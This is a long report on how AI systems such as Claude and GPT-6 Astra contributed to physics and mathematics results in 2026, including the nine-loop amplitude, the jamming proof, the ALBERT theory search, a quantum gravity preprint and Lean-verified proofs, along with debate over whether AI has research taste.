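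The challenge concerned planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists use it to try out methods, though it does not describe real particles. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) calls the six-gluon amplitude the simplest nontrivial one in the theory. Dixon's collaborations had extended the calculation of this amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026). Von Hippel had worked on some of the intermediate calculations, and in *Hexagon Functions V* (4gravitons, 2019) he reported reaching seven loops for some types of particles and six for the rest.

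They got that far by avoiding the diagrams and using the "bootstrap" method instead. Physicists write down every form the answer could take, with unknown coefficients, and use physical requirements to eliminate candidates until one is left. Von Hippel compares the method to a word jumble, which fits because physicists can encode the L-loop answer as a sum of "words" of 2L letters.

For example, suppose an answer has two-letter words made from x and y:

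c₁xx + c₂xy + c₃yx + c₄yy

If swapping x and y must leave the answer unchanged, then c₁ = c₄ and c₂ = c₃. If the word xx is forbidden, c₁ and c₄ are zero. We can then find c₂ from the answer in one simple limit, without evaluating a diagram. The six-gluon amplitude uses an alphabet of nine letters, and at nine loops each word is 18 letters long, so there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ possible words before any requirement is imposed.

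Von Hippel picked these problems because known methods could in principle solve them but would, he thought, need far more computing power than researchers had. So he mainly meant the challenge to test whether AI could solve them without that much power.

### What Claude did in nine loops

According to *Some HEP-TH News*, two physicists at Anthropic asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve, then left it to work on the nine-loop one. The model was Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public on 1 September. It ran in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for researchers.

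Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways, by the direct bootstrap and from a form factor, a simpler quantity that describes how a single source produces three particles. Dixon's group had found that the form factor and the amplitude are related by "antipodal duality", in which reading each word of one backwards and relabelling the letters gives the other. The group had used this duality to reach eight loops.

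Extending the form-factor method directly to nine loops gave about 1.85 million unknowns, and the equations would not fit in the computer's memory. Claude cut the number of unknowns to about 76,000 by using symmetry and by predicting part of the answer from the duality. It worked with whole numbers throughout to avoid rounding errors, and repeated the calculation using different large prime numbers. On a single slice of the possible momenta, the final amplitude has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

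张 reports that the two calculations agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each calculation cost $1,000 to $2,000, almost all of it for running Claude. Running the code for the direct bootstrap cost about $100, according to IT之家.

Agreement between two methods rules out most slips. It protects less well against a misunderstanding common to both, since the same model wrote both sets of code from the same group's papers. But Dixon confirmed the result with his own tools about two weeks after Anthropic sent it to him on 1 September. The files are public.

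In an addendum to *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), Dixon wrote that he was not heartbroken, as IT之家 reports. His group had been stuck on nine loops since 2023 and was training its own much smaller neural networks to predict the answer. It had tools ready to check any machine-generated candidate. Claude had used methods that he and his collaborators developed, he noted, and had delivered the result in their format. He felt he was checking Claude's work while it checked theirs. He thought Claude might understand their 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except his co-authors.

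Like Claude, Song He of the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing and two colleagues reached nine loops. On 17 September they published the core data of the amplitude from two to nine loops. They used GPT-6 for some of the constraints but built the framework themselves. According to von Hippel, they got most of the result with much less help from AI. Their work makes it harder to argue that the problem was beyond human theorists or that it needed an autonomous agent.

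It also confirms that the challenge was easier than von Hippel had thought. The calculation needed neither vast computing power nor a new technique, so it did not test whether AI could get around a computational limit. Claude showed that it could carry out a long procedure with little room for error, without an expert's guidance. Von Hippel had expected good scientific AI systems to manage this by then, though he doubts that they could have done it six months earlier.

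Anthropic paid von Hippel for his time, at a rate he describes as mid-range for his journalism. He says the company proposed only light edits and that he signed nothing. He has not seen the logs of Claude's work and is relying on Anthropic's account of how little help Claude had. Since the model is public, other physicists can try similar problems, and he expects any exaggeration to be discovered quickly.

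This is the strongest case so far on the project reading. Claude produced a correct, publishable answer to an assigned question before a specialist group that had been trying for about three years. The main reservations are that Claude chose the most promising problem from a short list, its method came from specialists, and the problem was unusually easy to check. Woit wonders whether such tools will let anyone with a couple of thousand dollars replace amplitude experts. In this case, that person would still have needed someone like Dixon to confirm the answer.

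### A missing proof and a missing coefficient

The method for the nine-loop calculation was available in the literature. Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Francesco Zamponi had no such method for the problem they gave Claude Opus 4.7. They wanted a proof about jamming, the process by which loose grains, bubbles or other particles suddenly lock into a rigid whole as they are packed more densely.

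Near the jamming point, quantities such as the number of very small gaps between particles follow power laws. The exponents describe how fast these quantities change. For hard spheres in an infinite number of dimensions, where the theory is simplest, two of the exponents appeared to satisfy

a + b = 1

Numerical calculations agreed with this to very high precision, but nobody had proved it. Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* (2026) reports that Claude derived most of a proof with minimal supervision. Parisi and Zamponi pointed out inaccuracies in an early version, and Claude corrected the argument. A smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, helped with minor steps. The physicists also cut passages they found unclear.

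The AI's contribution was more inventive here than in the nine-loop calculation because it had to find the argument, but it was also less autonomous because experts found the faults. The physicists posed the question, and Claude could use the numerical evidence to decide which conclusion to aim for, which made a proof easier to find than if the claim might have been false.

In November an unreleased Anthropic model worked on a question that physicists had posed in 2003. In some theories of quantum gravity, heating a gas of particles eventually turns it into a black hole. The same event can also be described as a phase change in a theory like the one in the nine-loop problem, placed on the surface of a four-dimensional ball. Physicists knew that this change is abrupt when the theory's forces are strong. The question was whether it is also abrupt when the forces are weak.

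Near the transition, they can describe the system by a quantity u that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The system settles where a function of roughly this form is smallest:

F(u) = a u² + b u⁴

The coefficient a changes with temperature. If b is positive, the lowest point moves gradually away from zero as a falls below zero. If b is negative, the system jumps, as water does when it boils. But b appears only at three loops, and nobody had managed to calculate it for this theory.

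According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), several copies of the model worked on separate parts of the problem under the direction of a managing copy. They found

b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ²

where λ measures the strength of the interaction. The minus sign means that the transition is abrupt. The calculation also gives three possible states, which match the three on the gravity side: a hot gas, a small unstable black hole and a large stable one.

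The copies checked the work with several independent programs and reproduced known results. They obtained some coefficients by only one method, but according to the preprint any error in those would be too small to change the sign. A physicist had assigned the problem and checked the answer against known special cases. No independent referee had reviewed the preprint when the news appeared, so it is weaker evidence than the nine-loop result that Dixon verified. The preprint also leaves open whether the transition stays abrupt at every strength between weak and strong.

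### How leading theorists use AI

By autumn 2026, some of the best-known theorists were using AI in their own research. Understanding AI reports that Edward Witten credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena acknowledged OpenAI models in two papers that year. He uses them to search the literature and do calculations, including some that in the past "were maybe too long".

Andreas Karch runs agents around the clock. After Astra found the error in his answer for TheoPhysEval, he began giving it one of his old papers to check each day, and it has produced comments on nearly all of them. This may be as useful as new calculations, since nobody else is likely to recheck a theorist's old papers one by one.

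Schwartz has expanded his use of AI the most. In March he typically had four or five projects going at once and moved between them, reading the output and sending new prompts. In October he counted 20 sessions on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents, or 200 to 400 agents in all. But he wrote in March that most of the ambitious problems he was trying failed. More agents allow more attempts, but their number is weak evidence of how many produce good physics.

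Daniel Harlow of MIT has found AI less useful. He says that most of the work in his part of the field is figuring out what to do, and that by the time he has a calculation to perform he is "like 95% done already". Doing the last 5% ten times faster would save less than 5% of his time. He uses LLMs mainly to learn about distant areas of physics and find ideas to borrow. Schwartz's projects involve long calculations, so LLMs can speed up much more of his work.

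The companies have an interest in these accounts. OpenAI gives Karch a free, normally expensive ChatGPT subscription, and Anthropic gives Schwartz tokens to see what he can do with them. Both physicists are open about this and report AI's errors as well as its successes. But a theorist who had to pay for 400 agents might use far fewer.

### How far autonomy grew in a year

In December 2025 Claude needed Schwartz to keep it on task, tell it what to check and find its central mistake. By September 2026 a newer Claude could work for days from a one-sentence prompt. On the scale used by Fleming and colleagues, Claude had moved from a supervised research assistant to an autonomous scientific assistant. In the black-hole calculation, a model also took over dividing up and coordinating the work.

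The difference between the problems explains some of this progress. In a bootstrap calculation, a wrong equation often leaves no solution, and an agent can test its code against the known answers at lower loops. Errors were harder to detect in Schwartz's problem, because a wrong factorisation formula still produced believable curves. Claude may therefore have become much better at long calculations without becoming equally good at noticing a false starting point.

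Giving Schwartz's original one-paragraph prompt to a newer model would be a more direct comparison. But his paper has been online since January 2026, so a fair test would need an unpublished problem of the same kind.

Published successes also give little indication of how often such projects fail, because none of these accounts reports how many comparable problems the same system failed to solve. It is reasonable to conclude that by autumn 2026 AI could complete some projects without expert help when the literature contained a reliable method and the answer was easy to check. The jamming proof suggests that AI could sometimes find the method as well, although physicists had to correct it in that case.

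| Case | Who chose the question | Source of the method | What AI did | Who checked it, and errors found | Cost | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-parameter, December 2025 | Schwartz | Published methods, with Schwartz's guidance | Calculations, plots and text | Schwartz found the central error; GPT and Gemini found others | 36 million tokens; two weeks | Anthropic published his essay and later gave him tokens |
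| Single-minus gluons, February 2026 | Strominger | Physicists' small cases; the proof came from AI | General formula and proof | The physicists, for a week; no errors reported | Not public | Two of five authors worked for OpenAI |
| Jamming proof, July 2026 | Parisi and Zamponi | Largely AI | Most of the proof | Parisi and Zamponi found inaccuracies | Not reported | None reported |
| Nine loops, September 2026 | Volovich and von Hippel; Claude picked it from a list | Papers by Dixon and colleagues | The whole calculation, in two ways | Dixon, for two weeks; no errors found | $1,000–2,000 for each way | Anthropic staff ran it; Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article |
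| Black-hole coefficient, November 2026 | A physicist, from a question posed in 2003 | Three-loop calculation in a known theory | The calculation and most of the checks | The physicist, in known special cases; no referee yet | Not reported | Unreleased Anthropic model |

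## Choosing questions and constructing new theories

In all five of the projects just described, people supplied the question or the list it came from. Sceptics of the research reading expect this to continue. Their argument has three premises:

1. Leading physicists do better work than others mainly because they choose better questions and form new concepts.
2. Current AI is weak at both.
3. Nothing in the way developers now train AI will fix this by 2030.

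If all three are true, AI may calculate better than anyone alive and still not match Witten's research.

### What the best physicists do differently

Chandra and colleagues describe the main aim of theoretical physics as constructing theories of the physical world. Calculation comes late in that work, and Daniel Harlow says it comes in the last 5% of his own.

The history of the strong nuclear force shows that a correct calculation can fall well short of a discovery. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that in one kind of theory the force between quarks weakens as the quarks get closer. The result depended on a minus sign, and it allowed physicists to identify the correct theory of the strong force. Gerard 't Hooft had found the same sign a year earlier and mentioned it at a meeting in Marseille, but he did not publish it. The other three, who saw what it meant for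 the strong force, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize.

But 't Hooft won a Nobel Prize too, for work he began as a graduate student. In 1971 he showed that a class of theories, which includes today's theory of the weak force, gives finite answers. His adviser, Martinus Veltman, had chosen that question and worked on it for years. So physicists can do Nobel-winning work on questions someone else chose, and an AI might do the same, though that would not satisfy the research reading.

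### What physicists say about AI's taste

Schwartz defines taste as "the intangible sense about which research directions might lead somewhere". He thinks that people acquire it through long experience and that he can now tell fairly quickly whether an idea is promising. He believes LLMs can't tell which of their many ideas are worth trying until they have tried them. In March 2026 he wrote that they had "no clue what an interesting problem is yet".

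Suvrat Raju and the other organisers of TheoPhysEval saw the same weakness in newer models. When they asked agents to propose problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull. They also found that the agents lacked the skill of switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is still interesting, as Einstein did with his narrow question of 1911.

All of this is testimony, and Chandra and colleagues make no claim about future AI. They say that physicists are far from a consensus on what makes a problem interesting, so they are comparing agents with a standard that physicists only partly share. Physicists may also judge a problem more harshly if they know an agent proposed it. Schwartz, however, has ties to Anthropic that give him some reason to be generous to the models, which makes his criticism more credible.

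### Blind ratings of AI's ideas

Better-controlled evidence comes mainly from AI research, where people can test an idea within weeks. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language processing write proposals, and had an LLM write others on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know which were which rated the LLM's ideas as more novel, giving them an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the researchers' ideas. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the LLM generated were distinct.

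The same researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores fell much more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones, and the LLM's lead disappeared. The LLM was better at writing proposals that looked promising than at finding ones that would succeed, much as Schwartz says. But it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

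In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents built on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Because people had chosen the questions, the study tested judgement during a project more than the choice of a topic. METR's November exercise comes closer to testing that choice. Models designed AI evaluations, and none of the evaluations proved useful.

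Natural scientists have also rated AI's ideas. Gu and Krenn asked more than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to score some 4,400 ideas that an LLM had tailored to their work (*Interesting Scientific Idea Generation Using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, 2024). They rated about a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. An AI with that hit rate is useful to someone who can pick out the interesting ones, but an interesting proposal may still fail, as the execution study found.

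GPT-5 supplied one of the best-known AI ideas in physics, for Steve Hsu's paper on changes to quantum theory. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri called the idea neat and wrote that he would have been quite impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with it, although he thought the AI had blind spots about the literature. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who writes the blog superposer, was harsher, objecting that the paper's criterion did not address the theories under discussion and that none of the LLMs he consulted had noticed. Here too, an attractive idea did worse under expert scrutiny, though this is only one case.

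### The historical test

Sceptics also question whether AI can form new concepts, such as curved spacetime. To test this, researchers could train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested such a test in early 2026. In his version, an AI would get everything people knew before 1911 and would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

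It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Developers have to train a new LLM because they can't tell an existing one to forget Einstein. Many old books survive in later editions with modern introductions and notes, and a few misdated pages could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model, so a failure might only mean that the model was too weak to do any physics. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained models on texts up to 1913, but these models are small and meant for studying history.

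Experimenters who know general relativity can also leak the answer, by giving hints that point towards it or by picking the right theory out of a thousand attempts.

The cut-off date also determines how much the model has to do. By 1911 Einstein had published his argument about the accelerating box, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians knew how to describe curved spaces. A model with that cut-off would start with the question and most of the mathematics. David Hilbert, who heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, was close to the final equations by November. A 1904 cut-off would be a much harder test of taste, because the model would have to discover special relativity and then notice its conflict with Newton's gravity.

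Zhang knew of no AI system that had independently gone from uninterpreted observations to a theory that others could check and use for predictions. Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of that process while limiting leaks of the answers to the AI.

### Parallel physical worlds

Zhang changed the laws of physics so that a model could not pass by remembering the real ones. In one of his three worlds, F = mv, so a force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

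A trial has four stages. The model reads everyday-language descriptions of 10 to 12 phenomena and works out rules that explain them. It rewrites the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, and then uses them to make numerical predictions about new situations. Finally, it reviews its work for errors. Each stage runs in a fresh session, so the model sees only the text of its earlier answers. Two LLMs mark the results, and if their marks differ too much, a person decides.

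Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would increase or decrease, but they often got the ratio wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

The F = mv world is simple enough to show how such a slip works. If someone pushes a cart from rest with a constant force for a time t, the cart travels a distance of

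½(F/m)t² in ordinary physics

(F/m)t in the F = mv world

Under both laws, a longer push moves the cart farther, but pushing for twice as long quadruples the distance in ordinary physics and only doubles it in the F = mv world.

Gemini and GLM made a similar mistake on the black-string problem, as did Claude in Schwartz's project. Relying on familiar laws is usually sensible in everyday research, but it is a handicap when constructing a new theory, which requires noticing exactly where those laws stop working. The models were bad at noticing, and in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an earlier error, the model's own review found none.

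Zhang selected the phenomena, so the models did not have to discover what needed explaining, and the stages of his design specified what to do next. The models failed most trials even with this help.

The results are too few for firm conclusions. A system that passes 20% of Decay World trials on average could fail 15 in a row by chance. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Physicists would have to attempt the same worlds before anyone could say that people are better at this.

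### ALBERT and the missing top quark

ALBERT, a system built at Brown University, comes closer to a historical test. In *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) gave it the particles known before 1990, a list that lacked the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. To keep out later knowledge, they trained a small network of 25 million parameters from scratch, without any physics papers.

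ALBERT writes a theory as a sequence of symbols, chosen from about 200, that stand for symmetries, particles and interactions. The physicists wrote a grammar that blocks any symbol that would make the theory ill-formed. The probability that ALBERT chooses symbol i next is

Pᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/T + Mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/T + Mⱼ)

Lᵢ is the network's score for symbol i, and a higher T makes the choice more random. Mᵢ is 0 for a permitted symbol and −∞ for a forbidden one, so forbidden symbols have zero probability. Even with strict limits on their size, more than 10⁵⁰ theories are possible.

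The network first learned the grammar from 100,000 randomly generated theories. It then learned by trial and error to propose theories that pass three checks:

- Quantum corrections must not break the theory's symmetries.
- Forces must be weak enough for the usual methods of calculation to work.
- New particles that detectors could easily have seen must be too heavy for the collider to have produced.

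Theories that passed earned a higher reward the better they agreed with experiment. The only experimental data was the mass of the W boson (a carrier of the weak force), as measured at CERN's LEP collider.

ALBERT filled in all three missing particles. It also predicted the masses of two of them, here in GeV, the usual unit for particle masses:

| Particle | ALBERT's prediction | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|
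| Top quark | 178.9 ± 5.0 | 172.52 ± 0.33 |
| Higgs boson | 146.9 ± 17.4 | 125.20 ± 0.11 |

By Alexander and colleagues' own figures, the top quark prediction is about 1.3 standard deviations from the measured value. This is still good agreement, but they describe it as within one standard deviation.

The physicists had supplied much of the answer, however. The check on symmetries almost demands a top quark by itself. One consequence of it is that the electric charges in each family of particles must add up to zero, counting each quark three times because quarks come in three "colours". For the top quark, the bottom quark, the tau and the tau neutrino, in that order, the sum is

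3 × (+2/3) + 3 × (−1/3) + (−1) + 0 = 0

Without the top quark, it is −2. Physicists used this kind of reasoning to argue for a top quark long before Fermilab found it in 1995, and they had also estimated its mass from LEP data.

The predicted masses also call for some caution. A heavier top quark raises the predicted mass of the W boson and a heavier Higgs boson lowers it, so many pairs of top and Higgs masses fit a single measurement equally well. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one measurement cannot distinguish between theories with several free parameters, and they rely on the three checks to rule out more of them. The two masses must therefore depend partly on limits that people built into the search. The W measurement also comes from LEP's second phase, which began in 1996, so ALBERT worked with data that nobody had in 1990.

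ALBERT can search a huge number of theories, but only those its grammar can express. Two problems in astronomy illustrate this limit. Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he had predicted. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. A system like ALBERT might repeat the success with Neptune, but it could not explain Mercury's orbit by curved spacetime, as Einstein did, unless someone had already put that concept into its grammar.

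### A quantum theory of gravity written with Astra

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a far more ambitious theory, a way to describe gravity in empty space using quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran worked closely with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, for several months and used about 400 million tokens, eleven times as many as Schwartz's project, according to the Russian report *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026). OpenAI provided the computing power. Chandrasekaran also works there, although the preprint's title page gives only his Stanford affiliation.

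Physicists usually start with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it. At high precision their calculations produce infinities that the standard methods cannot remove. Chandrasekaran starts with a "causal diamond", the region enclosed by the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He solves the part of Einstein's equations that restricts what can happen on the diamond's boundary, then applies quantum mechanics to the quantities that remain free.

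He claims that this gives finite answers. His test case is the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion in powers of Newton's constant G gives infinity. A much simpler integral, which is not from the preprint, shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln[(1 + G)/G]

The result is finite for any positive G. But if we expand in powers of G before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/k, which grows without limit. So an infinity can come from the order of the steps instead of from the theory. This makes the claim plausible in principle but does not show that gravity works this way.

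Chandrasekaran also claims that a large but finite diamond has only a finite number of independent quantum states. His construction reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy, a correction to it that Ashoke Sen had found by another method, and Einstein's equations at low energies.

The preprint addressed an old question, and the available accounts suggest that a person made the main choices. In October, Chandrasekaran had described how he works with agents on another project, about what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. He stressed that it takes human judgement to tell whether a result is legitimate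 or relevant. If he worked the same way on gravity, the preprint would not support the research reading even if the theory were correct.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, congratulated him, but several physicists were dismissive. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Oppenheim wrote that the work did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. Oppenheim also had Claude review the preprint, and it found more than a dozen faults. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in the preprint and thought it overlapped with many existing ideas.

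IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Woit called the quantum gravity paper a "publicity stunt". He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims and that none had held up. In his view, this one differed only because a machine had written it and a company with a record of misleading claims about physics had paid for it.

Woit's argument is a good reason for low expectations, but it does not identify a mistake. Oppenheim criticizes the physics itself, though Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he defends a rival theory. Claude's list of faults is weak evidence until a physicist has checked it. Oppenheim warned in his essay on science slop that an LLM will probably praise a *Nature* paper in which he sees significant mistakes.

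*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* reports more specific objections from an unnamed critic. In general relativity, the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that the preprint introduces this requirement as an axiom without proving that a consistent quantum theory can satisfy it together with the other axioms. If so, the gap is serious, because the later results depend on such a theory existing. Xataka adds that a footnote describes one step in the argument for states inside the diamond as heuristic, meaning reasonable but unproven. The theory also leaves out matter and so far makes no measurable predictions.

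According to Rzeczpospolita, Kajuri said the preprint contained so much material that it would have taken years to produce before AI. An agent can evidently help one physicist work out a proposed theory in great detail within months, whether or not the theory is good.

Woit does not reject all work by physicists at OpenAI. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he wrote with interest in October about a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at the company. Physicists can calculate the strong force by replacing spacetime with a grid of points, but for about fifty years they have struggled to do the same for the weak force. Craig cites nearly 60 papers with proposals for doing so. He picked one that Martin Lüscher had worked out for a simpler case in 1998 and few people had since tried to extend. Craig suggested a strategy, and Astra led the proof after several rounds with outside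 experts.

As far as Woit knew, Craig had never written about this area before. Woit found it interesting that Craig had identified an important problem outside his own field and used AI for some of the expertise he lacked.

### Whether developers can train taste

The sceptics' claim about training is harder to defend than their claim about current AI, because developers can already train a model to judge research ideas to some extent. Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas in AI research would do better in experiments (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). It was right 77% of the time on their full test, while ordinary models did no better than guessing. When it was compared with human experts on language-processing ideas, it scored 64% and they scored 49%.

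Physics has no comparable quick score, and it may take decades to tell whether a new theory is good. Developers could train a model on early citations instead, but such a model would have given a poor rating to Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper on the weak force. That paper received almost no citations until 't Hooft's result of 1971, although it is now one of the most cited in particle physics. The model would also learn to prefer fashionable topics, and Woit already blames fashion for much of what is wrong with fundamental theory.

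Developers might also make taste less necessary. Physicists need a sense of which ideas are promising because a bad choice can waste a year. If an agent can try an idea for a few dollars, it can try hundreds and keep the ones that work. But someone still has to recognise a good result, which was the hard part with 't Hooft's minus sign. Schwartz considered the early successes of automated "AI scientists" forced, because their developers ran hundreds or thousands of trials and defined the best one as interesting.

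Better examples may also become available. Physicists who work with agents all day often type out their reasons for dropping an idea, which papers rarely record. AI companies could train models on these records if the physicists agreed. Schwartz does not know whether experts will have to train LLMs to the level of a finished PhD or whether LLMs will train themselves. It is quite possible that neither approach will produce good taste by 2030. The sceptics make the stronger assumption that nothing in present training will work, and the results with GPT-4.1 are already some evidence against it.

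### Most theorists make no breakthrough either

Supporters of Kaplan's forecast can reply that most human theorists never form an important new concept either. They extend known results with known methods, and their work counts as theoretical physics. By that standard, an AI that lacks taste could still outperform most theorists.

AI may already be doing much of this ordinary work. According to an article in Understanding AI, physicists posted about 30% more papers in the high-energy theory section of the field's main preprint server from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. The article links the increase to AI. Schwartz told its author that many of the new papers were badly written but that the science was probably fairly solid.

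The reply supports the project reading but not the research reading, because the leading theorists whom AI would have to beat earned their position partly by introducing new concepts. Schwartz argues that when technical skill is widespread, the taste to come up with good ideas distinguishes great work. If agents make competent papers easy to produce, physicists will probably expect more than competence from the work they rank as best, which may make the research reading even harder to satisfy.

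## Checking results when there is no proof and little new data

AI agents can now write physics papers faster than physicists can check them. Mathematicians have a similar problem, but computers can do part of their checking, and developers can use the same kind of check to train better models. This is probably a large part of why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in physics.

### How a proof checker trains a model

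Lean, the language of the Yang-Mills code, requires a justification for every step. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2k and 2m, then

2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

which is twice a whole number. A mathematician would stop there. In Lean, someone also has to justify the equals sign by citing the rule for taking out a common factor. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms or from theorems it has already checked. It would reject 2(k + m + 1), however persuasive the surrounding text. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

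Developers can use the kernel to reward a model during trial-and-error training:

1. They give the model a theorem in Lean without its proof.
2. The model writes several candidate proofs.
3. The kernel checks each one. A valid proof scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
4. The training software adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to write the valid proofs and less likely to write the others.
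5. The cycle repeats with new theorems, which get harder as the model improves.

In a common version of step 4, the weight of each attempt is its score minus the average score for that theorem. If two of eight attempts are valid, the average is 0.25, so each valid proof gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. The theorems therefore have to be ones the model can prove sometimes but not always.

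When a proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs, nobody has to read them, and smooth writing doesn't help a proof pass. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this kind of program a "sound, deterministic verifier", meaning that it accepts only valid proofs and always gives the same result for the same proof. They also describe systems in which a model proposes its own conjectures and tries to prove them, so people need not supply the training problems.

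Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that experts still have to confirm that the code states the problem correctly and contains no hidden extra assumptions.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument, as they do in First Proof. For its first round, in February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, but later accepted that one of them was wrong.

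In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In late November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully checked it (HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

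Credit for it is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said OpenAI had taken the same route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already following with AI tools. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI pursued the problem when it heard that rivals were close, and that the company denies wrongdoing.

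On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, in 372 groups of related results. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

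About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematical works have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors that may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, which would be relevant to whether AI can choose research questions. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

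Alpöge's own result of 20 November has had the most thorough computer checks. He announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of theorems, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how these communities ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

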